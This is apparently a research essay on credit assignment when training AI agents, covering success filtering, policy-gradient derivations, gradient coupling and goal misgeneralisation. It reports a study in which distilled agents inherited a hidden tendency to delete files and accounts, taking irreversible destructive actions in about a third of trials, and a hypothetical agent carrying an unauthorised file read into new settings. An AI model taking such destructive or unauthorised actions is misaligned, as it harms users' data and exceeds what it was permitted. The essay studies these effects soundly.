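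Paster and colleagues propose grouping the recordings so that the groups carry no information about luck, and using each group's average reward as the target. On the gambling task, their method scored the maximum of 1.0, while the Decision Transformer scored at most −0.02. On the number game 2048, their method scored 0.81, compared with 0.57 for the Decision Transformer.

An expert may also succeed because it knows something that the recordings leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The recordings include the expert's choice and what was in the box, but not what the expert knew. A model trained on them picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the chance of finding one is one half. Every recording ends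 in success, so keeping only the successful ones would change nothing.

The learner could see the brake light, but it cannot see what the expert knows here. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) draws this distinction between visible nuisance variables and confounders that only the expert observes. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) also considers noise hidden from both expert and learner. The two-agent example resembles the prize box because the learner cannot see what causes both the action and the success.

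Ortega and colleagues show that a learner can treat its own actions as evidence of what the expert knew. They simulated a slot machine with five arms and an expert who usually pulled the best one. A model that imitated this expert treated its own earlier pulls as a sign of which arm was best. In one run, it pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. When the calculation treated past pulls as interventions, which give no evidence of what the expert knew, the model explored and found the best arm.

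Something similar could happen with a side action. In the two-agent example, the strong agent produced 92% of the successes that include the action and 43% of those that don't. If the action comes early, a student that has just taken it will predict that the rest of the attempt looks like the strong agent's work. If the student has the skill to work that way, the action will raise its chance of success, even though it had no effect for either teacher. If the strong agent relied on knowledge that the student lacks, the student will copy the way it behaves without getting the same results.

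According to Ortega and colleagues, the problem shrinks when the observations reveal the hidden cause, and disappears when nothing relevant is hidden. Long agent histories probably help, because they contain many clues about who is acting. Collecting more recordings of the same kind does not help. The solution they describe is to let the learner act and ask the expert what it would do at each point, which is impossible with recordings alone.

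*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) applies a version of this to coding agents. The student starts an attempt and an expert model takes over partway, so the student learns how the expert continues from the student's own history. The student trains only on the expert's part, and only when the final result passes all the tests. Any useless steps the expert takes in a passing attempt therefore stay in the training data.

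### Fine-tuning agents on successful attempts

Filtering by success improves agents. In an experiment by Slinko and colleagues, a Qwen2.5-Coder-32B model solved 7.0% of SWE-bench Verified before fine-tuning. Training it on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed trajectories raised this to 28.5%, and training it on only the successful ones raised it to 30.9%. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports a larger effect of filtering for GLM-4.6, whose average score on five benchmarks was 0.405 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on unfiltered trajectories lowered the score to 0.205, while fine-tuning on filtered ones raised it to 0.421. A model that copied its own unfiltered attempts exactly would not change, so the drop suggests that real fine-tuning can differ greatly from this idealised update.

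Slinko and colleagues also had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, label individual steps as good, harmful or unnecessary without access to the outcome of the attempt. It labelled 4.1% of the steps in successful attempts and 7.1% of the steps in failed attempts as harmful. The student solved 32.2% of the tasks when trained on all the successful attempts and on the failed ones without the steps labelled harmful.

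This method still trains the student on unnecessary steps, such as redundant exploration, from both successful and failed attempts. Removing these steps would be difficult, because the labelling model found only 22% of the steps that human annotators had called unnecessary, and about three quarters of the steps it flagged as unnecessary were false alarms. Also dropping the steps that the model had labelled harmful from successful attempts lowered the result to 29.4%. Perhaps some of those steps were useful, since human annotators gave a different label to about 40% of the steps that the model marked as harmful in the annotated sample. The experiment did not measure how often the student itself took unnecessary steps.

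*HyperEyes* (2026) instead uses length to remove waste from successful attempts. To train a search agent, it allows only a few turns at first and gradually more, and for each query it keeps the shortest attempt that succeeds. It then discards attempts with actions that yielded no information, which left 30,000 trajectories from 271,000 queries. Keeping the shortest attempt should make inert actions rarer if they take an extra turn, but extra calls made in parallel within one turn don't add to the length. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that selecting only clean successes can also remove examples of a mistake followed by its correction, which can teach a student how to recover.

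Removing every instance of an action from the training data may not stop a student model from learning it. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to prefer deleting files and accounts. They then had it write plans for harmless tasks and discarded every plan that mentioned deletion. On ambiguous tasks, students trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. In a simulation that carried out their actions, 33.9% of their attempts destroyed something irreversibly, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model and 11.2% for a student whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format.

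In the first test, the results ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. The filter selected plans by keyword rather than by success, so the experiment does not show what an outcome filter would do. Dang and colleagues could not identify how the habit was passed on. The filter itself is one possible cause, because it removed 39% to 84% of the teacher's plans and so changed which tasks the student was trained on. But the habit also passed to larger models for which the filter kept most of the data.

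The ambiguous tasks neither requested nor forbade deletion, so deleting something was not clearly overreach. When the instructions forbade it, the students almost always complied, taking destructive actions in 0% to 3% of trials in nearly every condition and 14.1% in one. The students' learned tendency to delete therefore applied mostly when the user had left the choice open.

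## Why training on an agent's own attempts should leave inert actions alone

Someone who trains a model on recordings often can't tell why the recorded agent took an action. When an agent trains on its own attempts, we know how each action was chosen. The model used the history to compute a probability for every possible next action, and the computer picked one using a random number. The history therefore affects the choice only through those probabilities, and the only other influence is the random number.

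The random number is unrelated to how hard the bug is or whether the agent is about to make a mistake. Suppose many attempts have reached exactly the same point, and the agent then scans unrelated files in some of them. Chance alone determines which attempts include the scan, just as it determines which patients receive the drug in a randomised trial. A trial can give the drug to severe cases more often than to mild ones, as long as the researchers compare severe cases with each other. Similarly, the agent can scan more often after some histories than others, as long as we compare attempts with the same history.

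On-policy training uses attempts that the current policy has just produced. In their survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe a policy as a soft intervention, which sets the probabilities of the actions instead of forcing one of them. In do-operator notation, this is $do(a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s))$. They conclude that on-policy training can learn the effects of actions directly, whereas an agent that reuses data from elsewhere may suffer from spurious correlations.

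### The expected update

The argument that training leaves an inert action alone has three premises:

1. The policy draws the action $a$ at random, with probabilities that depend only on the history $s$.
2. Given that history, the chance of success is the same whichever action the policy draws.
3. The update multiplies the reward $R$, minus a baseline $b$ that does not depend on the draw, by the score function $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$.

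The score function is the gradient of the log-probability from the policy gradient formula. It follows from the premises that the product of advantage and score function is zero on average. Write $V(s)$ for the chance of success from this point, which is the same for every action. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\middle|\, s\right]
&= (V(s)-b)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\\
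&= (V(s)-b)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\\
&= (V(s)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\\
&= (V(s)-b)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line averages over the draw, and $V(s)-b$ moves outside the sum because it is the same for every action. The second uses the rule for differentiating a logarithm. The last holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, so changing the parameters can't change their sum.

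Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, uses these steps to prove the standard result that rewards received before an action drop out of its expected update. An action can't affect rewards the agent has already received, and an inert action doesn't affect the final reward either, so the same cancellation applies to that reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general rule that adding or removing a term that does not depend on the sampled action leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

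The baseline doesn't have to be accurate for the pushes to cancel. If an attempt is going well, $V(s)$ may be far above $b$, so attempts with and without a scan both tend to have positive advantages. The attempts without a scan then make scanning less likely, which offsets the push from those with one.

GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but the advantage still depends only on those rewards. Given the history, the scan doesn't affect any of them, so the average advantage is again the same with and without it.

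The derivation shows that the gradient is zero for every parameter of the model, including those the model also uses in many other situations. However, the derivation covers only the part of the update that comes from the decision whether to scan. The other decisions in the attempt may still change the same parameters.

Even when the average update to an inert action is zero, individual updates are noisy. *Causal Policy Gradient for Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation* (2023) reduces this noise for robots that move a base and an arm together. The method estimates which parts of the reward each part of an action can affect, then updates that part of the action using only those rewards. If the estimate is correct, the updates become less noisy and their average stays the same. An outcome reward is a single number, so it has no parts to leave out. To reduce the noise in that case, the developer would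 have to know in advance which actions are inert.

### A thorough or a quick approach

An inert action can be more common in successful attempts even when training does not push its probability up or down. Suppose an agent starts each attempt to fix a bug by writing either a thorough plan or a quick one, each with 50% probability. Attempts with a thorough plan succeed 80% of the time, and those with a quick plan 40%. The agent then scans unrelated files 60% of the time after a thorough plan and 20% of the time after a quick one. The scan has no effect on success in either case.

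In 100 attempts with exactly these proportions, 60 succeed. The baseline is therefore 0.6, so the advantage is +0.4 for each success and −0.6 for each failure.

| Plan | Scan | Attempts | Successes | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | yes | 30 | 24 | +6 |
| Thorough | no | 20 | 16 | +4 |
| Quick | yes | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| Quick | no | 40 | 16 | −8 |

Attempts with a scan succeed 70% of the time (28 of 40), and attempts without one succeed 53% of the time (32 of 60). The advantages of the attempts with a scan add up to +4, or 0.04 per attempt when averaged over all 100. We get the same figure by taking the share of attempts with both a scan and a success, and subtracting the overall success rate times the share of attempts with a scan (0.28 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.04). This seems to show that training will make scanning more likely.

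To find how training changes the agent's tendency to scan, we multiply each advantage by the score function. Suppose a logit, an adjustable number, controls how likely the agent is to scan after a thorough plan. Its score function is 1 minus the probability of scanning if the agent scans, and minus that probability if it doesn't. With a probability of 0.6, that is +0.4 with a scan and −0.6 without one. The thorough attempts with a scan contribute 6 × 0.4 = +2.4, and those without one contribute 4 × (−0.6) = −2.4, so the total is zero.

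After a quick plan, the score function is +0.8 with a scan and −0.2 without one. The attempts with a scan contribute −2 × 0.8 = −1.6, and those without one contribute −8 × (−0.2) = +1.6, so the total is again zero. If a single number controlled scanning after both kinds of plan, the total push on it would also be zero, because it would be the sum of the totals for the two plans.

The tally is misleading because it leaves out the attempts without a scan. Thorough attempts do better than the baseline with or without a scan, so those without one make the agent less likely to scan after a thorough plan. The scan looks beneficial in the tally only because it occurs more often after a thorough plan, which is the real source of the benefit.

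The tally was correct for a directory listing at the start of an attempt because all the attempts had the same history then, and their advantages added up to zero. Here the thorough attempts have a total advantage of +10 and the quick ones −10, so a tally over attempts with the same history would be correct only if we replaced the overall baseline with the success rate for that history.

Training does reinforce the choice of a thorough plan, because that choice raises the success rate from 40% to 80%. Scans therefore become more common too, as directory listings did when filtering for success favoured careful plans. A developer who only counted scans might conclude that training had reinforced them, even though the probability of a scan after a thorough plan had not changed.

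The updates cancel on average, so they don't push the agent to scan more or less often after a thorough plan. If it scanned after 60% of thorough plans before training, the expected update leaves that rate at 60%.

### When an action adds risk

Trained agents sometimes repeat actions that achieve nothing. A common explanation is that the outcome reward credits flawed steps whenever an attempt succeeds despite them. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL* that flawed steps also occur in failed attempts, often more frequently, so their total credit should be negative.

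They support this with a simple model. An agent takes a certain action with probability $q$. It fails with probability $p$ if it doesn't take the action and with probability $p + r$ if it does, so $r$ is the added risk. Its overall success rate is $1 - p - qr$. Attempts with the action succeed at the rate $1 - p - r$, which is lower than the overall rate by $r(1 - q)$. Since a fraction $q$ of the attempts contain the action, its expected advantage, before division by the standard deviation, is

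$$q \cdot \big(-r(1-q)\big) = qr(q-1).$$

Like the 0.04 above, this is the sum of the advantages of the attempts with the action, divided by the number of all attempts. If the action adds ten percentage points of risk and the agent takes it half the time, the result is −0.025. If the action reduces the risk, $r$ is negative and the result is positive. If the action doesn't change the risk, $r = 0$ and the expected advantage is zero, which agrees with the derivation.

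The result is also zero when $q = 1$, because there are then no attempts without the action to compare with. The penalty is weak when $q$ is just below 1. If an agent takes the risky action in 90% of its attempts, the action's expected advantage is −0.009, about a third of the penalty at 50%.

Liu and colleagues' model has no common causes. The agent's risk of failure without the action is always $p$, and taking the action changes it by $r$. In the example with the two kinds of plan, a researcher who ignored the plans would find a failure rate of 46.7% without a scan and 30% with one. The difference, $r = -0.167$, isn't the effect of the scan, so although the formula is correct, with $q = 0.4$ it yields the misleading tally of +0.04.

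Liu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their paper. An action that appears more often in successful trajectories could have a positive expected advantage, and training might then continue to reinforce it. The tally can be positive for this reason, but the expected update need not favor the action. The decision to scan receives a positive expected push only if scanning is associated with success among attempts that have the same history. If an action adds risk at every point where the agent might take it, the expected push from those decisions is negative, even if the action is more common in successes overall.

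Contrary to what the lemma suggests, training did not reduce how consistently Liu and colleagues' agents repeated themselves, even though repeated actions were more common in failed attempts. The researchers attribute this to gradient coupling, in which updates for good actions also strengthen similar bad ones.

### Conditions that can fail

Training has to meet five conditions for the scan's probability to stay the same. The attempts must come from the current policy, and there must be many of them. The update must be unbiased and must use the full history that the policy saw. Updates for other actions must not change the scan's probability.

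The attempts must be the policy's own. Suppose they come from an older version of the agent, which scanned after 60% of thorough plans, while the current version scans after only 40%. The current version's score function is +0.6 for a scan and −0.4 for no scan. Its average over the older version's choices is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.2 instead of zero. Thorough attempts have an average advantage of +0.2, so the update pushes the current version back towards the older version's scanning rate. Reweighting each choice by how much its probability has changed since the older version made it would remove this push. Recordings made by other agents can have the same problem more severely.

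The full history matters because it contains the plan. Suppose a developer deletes the plans after the agent has finished, before computing the update. If the model now gives a scan a probability of 40% in every attempt, the score function is +0.6 with a scan and −0.4 without one. The advantages sum to +4 over the 40 attempts with a scan and −4 over the other 60, so the total push is 4 × 0.6 + (−4) × (−0.4) = +4. The update now equals the tally, and training will reinforce the scan.

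Removing the plan before the agent decides whether to scan would not cause this problem, because the plan could then influence the decision only through text that the agent can still see and that the update also uses. To avoid the problem, the update has to compute the probability of an action from the same text that the policy used when it drew the action.

Training has zero effect on an inert action only on average over many attempts, because any one group of attempts can differ from that average by chance. The update rule can also add its own bias, for example when clipping limits some changes and not others.

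Other actions can affect the scan even if every action has its own logit, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. As *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes, an update from one sampled action changes the probabilities of the other actions only through this normalisation. Suppose an agent has three options at some point:

| Option | Probability | Success rate | Advantage | Expected push on its logit |
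|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right file | 10% | 90% | +0.5 | +0.05 |
| Scan unrelated files | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Edit at random | 50% | 30% | −0.1 | −0.05 |

The overall success rate is 40%, so the scan is inert. In the first small update, the scan's logit doesn't change, but the random edit loses probability, and slightly more than half of that probability goes to the scan. This gain is temporary because the overall success rate rises above 40% as the agent opens the right file more often. The scan is then worse than average, so its expected advantage becomes negative.

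Liu and colleagues analyse a similar case with two harmful actions and a good one. They show that the less harmful action can become more likely for a while, as the worse one loses probability, but the good action still pulls ahead of it. So they argue that this effect can't explain why flawed actions persist after training. In a language model, an update for one action can also change the probabilities of others through shared parameters.

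### Misleading observations

The random draw randomises the agent's actions but not what the agent sees. For this reason, Deng and colleagues warn against assuming that on-policy training is immune to spurious correlations. In their example, a recommendation system may learn to select items by an incidental feature, such as clickbait wording, if the items that users click during training always have it. Its recommendations can then go wrong when that feature no longer accompanies what users want.

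In that example, recommending the items did lead to clicks, but the system relied on the wrong feature of the items, which is confusion over observations. With confusion over actions, training would favour an action that didn't help at all. Under its premises, the derivation rules out an expected push toward such an action. But it compares only the actions available at a fixed history, so it doesn't determine which features of the history the policy will rely on, or what the policy will do in histories unlike those in training.

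Much of the research on causal confusion in reinforcement learning concerns observations. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes a medical system that should order urgent care for heart attacks. Because arm pain often accompanies a heart attack, the system learns to respond to the pain and recommends emergency care for someone with a minor arm injury. Unlike the network that learned to brake when the dashboard light was on, an agent like this learns the correlation from its own experience rather than by copying an expert.

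The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on many levels. The only reward was 10, for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

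The trained agents reliably reached the coin. When Langosco and colleagues then placed it at random positions, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran skilfully to the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin. They had learned something closer to "move right" than to "get the coin". Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents' skills carry over to the new levels but the goal they appear to pursue is the wrong one.

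Moving right was useful in training because it brought the agent closer to the coin in every level, so reinforcing it was correct. But moving right always led to the coin, so the attempts gave the agent no evidence about whether to follow the coin or the direction. Even an update with no noise or bias would have had this problem. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) cites CoinRun as a case in which causal confusion leads an agent to pursue the wrong goal, rather than leaving it unable to pursue any.

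The agents did not ignore the coin entirely. Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible, and even the agents that had always seen it at the far right missed it less often than that. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and doing so in more levels improved it further.

Randomizing the coin's position intervenes on what the agent observes, which the agent's own random choices could not do. The positions don't have to cover the whole level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also find coins elsewhere. In another follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent again learned the wrong goal. A second agent also kept learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received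 no rewards, and reportedly pursued the coin.

In a related maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. They expect agents to learn a substitute goal like this when it correlates with the real goal in training and is easier to learn.

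In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of misleading observations in eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks. They built a correlation into each training environment and broke it in the test. In one driving task, traffic was heavy by day and light at night during training, but this pattern did not hold in the test. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, learned each task. With its training reward scaled to 1.00, its test reward was 0.56 in this driving task and ranged from 0.08 to 0.81 across all eight tasks.

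Such a drop could just mean that the test environments were harder. To train a more robust agent, Ding and colleagues broke the correlations by creating artificial situations, in which they replaced one feature of what the agent saw with its value from another moment. A learned model predicted what would happen next, and SAC trained on a mixture of these and real situations. This agent scored between 0.61 and 1.04 in the tests and at least 0.92 in the original environments. Its test scores suggest that reliance on the correlations caused much of the drop.

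SAC learns from a store of its own past attempts, so this experiment was not strictly on-policy. That probably matters little, because the agent would have met heavy traffic only by day in fresh attempts too.

Confusion over observations can also produce useless side actions. In another game that Langosco and colleagues adapted, an agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest. Only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys earned it nothing and delayed its reward.

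A coding agent could acquire a useless habit in the same way. Suppose it trains only on large, unfamiliar projects, where listing every directory helps it find the bug. The causal advantage of the listing is positive, so training correctly makes it more common. If the agent has never had to distinguish large projects from small ones, it may go on listing directories in a three-file project, where this is useless, even though training reinforced the listing only where it helped.

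## How reinforcement of useful actions spreads to useless ones

Updates from decisions in which an action has no effect do not, on average, make that action more or less likely. Updates from other decisions can still make it more likely, either by reinforcing a broader strategy that includes the useless action or by reinforcing a useful action that shares parameters with it. Both can happen even if every update is exact.

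### Habits that come with a way of working

In the example with thorough and quick plans, the agent scans unrelated files after 60% of thorough plans and 20% of quick ones, though the scans have no effect. At first it makes both kinds of plan equally often, so it scans in 40% of its attempts. Thorough plans succeed more often, so training makes them more common. Once 90% of the plans are thorough, the agent scans in 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56% of its attempts, although its scanning rate after each kind of plan hasn't changed.

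The rise of 16 percentage points equals the increase in the share of thorough plans (0.4) times the difference in scanning rate between thorough and quick plans (0.4). Even an agent that always wrote a thorough plan would scan in only 60% of its attempts. If scans had been more common with quick plans than with thorough ones, the same training would have made scans rarer.

This can happen only if training works partly by shifting the model between ways of working it already has. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, found such shifts on four kinds of mathematical problem. They sorted a model's solutions into patterns, such as checking the work after every step or only at the end. After training with PPO, the model used the patterns with high success rates more often, while the success rate of a given pattern sometimes hardly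 changed. They measured that rate by giving the model the opening of a solution in one pattern and letting it finish, so whatever normally leads the model to use that pattern can't distort the result.

A pattern of behavior can combine several actions, and training reinforces them together. If solutions with a check after every step succeed more often, training makes the checks more common, even if something else in those solutions is responsible for the success.

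Some sets of actions that are reinforced together include details that can't affect success. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch, so they knew what each model could have learned beforehand. The training data included three sets of worked mathematics problems in recognisably different formats, two with solutions in code and one with solutions in ordinary language. They then applied reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. A model with 150 million parameters soon wrote nearly all its answers in the format of one set, called TinyGSM, and its accuracy rose most during this switch.

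In another run, the model had been trained only on TinyGSM before reinforcement learning. It first used both single and double quotation marks around the descriptive note in each program, then settled on one kind during reinforcement learning, although the choice doesn't affect what the program computes. That kind may have spread because a better group of solutions happened to use it, but the shift could also have been due to chance.

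Reinforcement learning doesn't always select the approach that works best. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the other code dataset in the training data, the model converged on that dataset's format, even though its answers in the TinyGSM format had initially been more accurate. Overall accuracy fell. Small, exact updates would not lower the expected reward, so the updates in this run were probably too large or inexact.

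This kind of convergence also occurs in models that weren't built to demonstrate it. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) grouped the reasoning that models produced for 50 training problems and found that reinforcement learning had narrowed it to a few rigid patterns. If one of those patterns included a useless step, that step would become more common as the pattern did.

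### One parameter for two settings

Suppose an agent works in two equally common settings. In one, the bug report is vague, and reading a certain configuration file adds 0.30 to the chance of success. In the other, the report names the faulty line, and reading the file adds nothing. A single logit $\theta$ sets the probability $p$ of reading the file in both settings. Apart from a constant, the expected reward is

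$$J = \tfrac12\,(0.30\,p) + \tfrac12\,(0 \cdot p) = 0.15\,p,$$

and its gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = 0.15\,p(1-p).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the rate at which a probability changes with its logit. The gradient is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so training raises $p$ towards 1. On average, only decisions in the first setting contribute to this increase, but $p$ rises in the second setting too because the agent uses the same $p$ in both.

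A developer might try to stop the useless reads by subtracting 0.05 from the reward for each read. The gradient becomes

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,(0.30 - 0.05 - 0.05) = 0.10\,p(1-p).$$

Each read in the second setting now reduces reward, but reads there keep increasing because reading still raises the average reward across the two settings. Training would make reads less frequent if the penalty for reading exceeded 0.15, or if the penalty stayed at 0.05 and the first setting made up less than a sixth of the tasks.

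If the model fully distinguishes the two settings and has a separate logit for each, useful reads get a push proportional to 0.25 and useless reads get one proportional to −0.05, so useless reads become rarer. Without the penalty for reading, the push on useless reads is zero, so they stay as common as they were when the model learned the difference. An agent that was already reading the file in 95% of attempts in both settings would keep reading it in 95% of the attempts where doing so is useless.

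A real model is probably somewhere in between. Suppose the logit in each setting is the sum of a number shared by both settings and a number specific to that setting, and the update changes all of these numbers at the same rate. The table shows what happens to the useless reads if reads start at 50% in both settings.

| Parameters | No cost | Cost of 0.05 per read |
|---|---|---|
| One shared logit | Rise towards 100% | Rise towards 100%, more slowly |
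| Common and separate numbers | Rise, reaching 75% when useful reads reach 90% | Rise to about 63%, then fall |
| Two separate logits | Stay at 50% | Fall |

When there is both a shared number and a penalty, the useless reads rise at first because reinforcing the useful ones strongly raises the shared number. By the time the useful reads reach about 90%, few attempts without them remain for comparison, so this effect has weakened and the penalty outweighs it. To a developer who checked the agent early in training, the penalty would appear not to be working.

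The figures would be the same if the user had not authorised the read in the second setting. The agent would then have carried a useful, authorised habit into a setting where the read was unauthorised as well as useless.

### Gradient coupling in two text games

Liu and colleagues blame this spread through shared parameters, or gradient coupling, for repeated actions in their trained agents, which sometimes copied their previous action or went round in a loop. They studied it in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating an egg and putting it in the bin, and in ScienceWorld, a similar game with simple science experiments.

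To test for coupling, Liu and colleagues made a single update for one action from the game records, then measured how the log-probabilities of other actions had changed. Those log-probabilities shifted noticeably, although the update had not used the other actions.

The same sharing also affects behaviour. One agent had trained on tasks such as picking up an apple and heating it in the microwave. When the task was to cool the apple in the fridge, the agent picked it up and went to the microwave, which had been useful in training but didn't help with this task.

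They also compared the directions of whole updates using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The figures below are for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Each compares the average gradient on the task types used in training with the average gradient on other types.

| Samples compared | MATH (mathematics problems) | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
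|---|---|---|---|
| Successful with successful | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Successful with failed | 0.17 and 0.19 | 0.87 and 0.90 | 0.74 and 0.83 |
| Failed with failed | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

In ALFWorld, an update that makes successful samples more likely points in nearly the same direction as one that makes failed samples more likely. Training with GRPO did not reduce this similarity. However, both updates are averages over many samples, and anything the samples share, such as the long instructions at the start of every prompt, makes the averages more alike. The test with a single update is better evidence that reinforcing one particular action changes another.

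### When the penalty is too weak

In Liu and colleagues' lemma, an action with added risk $r$ and probability $q$ has an expected penalty of $rq(1-q)$, which is largest at $q = 0.5$. They call the range below 0.5 the safe regime because the penalty there grows as the action becomes more likely. Above 0.5 is the danger zone, where the penalty shrinks as the action becomes more likely, so reinforcement of similar good actions can keep raising the action's probability.

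The boundary depends on the strength of the coupling and is generally not at 0.5. Suppose coupling supplies a constant push of $0.16r$. The penalty equals this push at $q = 0.2$ and $q = 0.8$. An action that starts below 0.8 ends up at 0.2, and one that starts above 0.8 goes to 1. If the push is larger than $0.25r$, it exceeds the penalty at every probability, so the action goes to 1 wherever it starts.

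An inert action receives no penalty, so even a weak push from similar useful actions meets no resistance, whatever the action's probability.

In practice, the push fades as the useful action becomes reliable, as in the case of the configuration file. An appendix by Liu and colleagues derives when a harmful action starts to decline under these conditions. If $q_1$ is the probability of the useful action and $q_2$ that of the harmful one, the condition is

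$$q_2(1-q_2) \ge \xi\delta\, q_1(1-q_1).$$

$\xi$ is the benefit of the useful action divided by the harm of the other action, and $\delta$ is the share of each push that carries over. For the penalized file reads, $\xi$ is 0.25/0.05 = 5, and with common and separate numbers $\delta$ is one half. The useless reads therefore start to fall when $q_2(1-q_2)$ is 2.5 times $q_1(1-q_1)$, which happens in the table when $q_2$ is about 63% and $q_1$ is about 90%. If the harm is tiny compared with the benefit, $\xi$ is very large, and the decline may not start until long after the useful action is routine.

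### Training the agent to recognise bad actions

Liu and colleagues address this by training the agent directly to tell good actions from bad ones. During training, the agent also receives a situation and an action and writes several judgements of whether the action was good. Each judgement receives a reward of 1 if it matches a label and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO updates the model on these rewards as well. Learning to classify the actions should make the model represent good and bad ones differently, so that an update for one has less effect on the other.

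In the first version of the paper, the classifier raised GRPO's mean success rate on ALFWorld from 80.8% to 86.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 89.7% to 92.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. A later version, titled *Gradient Coupling*, includes types of task that were not in the agents' training. There, the classifier raised the mean from 63.9% to 68.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 76.2% to 80.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model improved only on the unfamiliar types, from 48.1% to 57.2%, while its success rate on the tasks it had trained on barely changed (92.9% without the classifier, 92.7% with it). This is roughly what one would expect if the classifier helps by separating situations that look alike.

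In another variant, the model DeepSeek-V3 condensed the judgements into advice about what to avoid, and Liu and colleagues added this advice to the agent's prompt during training. The advice was meant to move flawed actions out of the danger zone, so that the ordinary penalty could suppress them. Training with the advice raised the two means to 71.0% and 81.7%, even though the agents did not receive it in the tests.

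The labels make these results harder to interpret. An action counted as bad if the agent later returned to the same situation, and as good if it was the last step of a success. DeepSeek-V3 labelled further actions, and Liu and colleagues kept its label when at least four of five answers agreed. The agents repeated themselves less after this training, but the first rule labels repetition as bad, so this would probably have happened even if coupling had played no part. DeepSeek-V3's labels also add knowledge that the outcome reward doesn't contain, and this alone could have improved the agents.

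Some evidence suggests that the method reduces coupling. After training with the classifier, the gradients of a good and a bad sample were less similar than those of two good or two bad samples. The classifier also improved agents that already received rewards for individual steps, so it does more than substitute for such rewards. A control with scrambled labels would help separate the effect of the labels from that of the extra training.

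Agreement among five answers doesn't guarantee a correct label either. The model that labelled coding steps for Slinko and colleagues missed most of the unnecessary steps. Liu and colleagues' own agents remained mediocre judges in ALFWorld. On tasks they had trained on, their verdicts matched the labels 65.6% of the time for the 3-billion-parameter model and 69.4% for the larger one.

These games also differ greatly from a coding agent's work. In ALFWorld, the prompt lists the permitted actions, an attempt has at most 30 steps, and each prompt is nearly a copy of the one before. A coding agent writes its own commands and sees far more varied text, so its situations may be easier to tell apart, although its prompts also share long instructions and histories. The gap between MATH and ALFWorld in the table suggests that coupling depends heavily on the task, so it would have to be measured again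 for coding.

### Penalties spread too

Coupling can also make a good action less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that, during GRPO training, penalties on wrong answers can cause correct answers to gain little probability or even lose some. Liu and colleagues take their formula for coupling from this paper.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) demonstrates this with a single update to each of two copies of a model. One copy received the standard GRPO update, and the other received an update that left out the wrong answers. On most questions, the second copy's confidence in the correct answers rose considerably more than the first's.

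The same can happen to agents that use tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) proves that a correct action gains less probability, or loses some, when the incorrect responses have similar internal representations. The effect is stronger if the model initially gave the incorrect responses a low probability. The proof covers the usual set-up, in which the update excludes the text that tools return.

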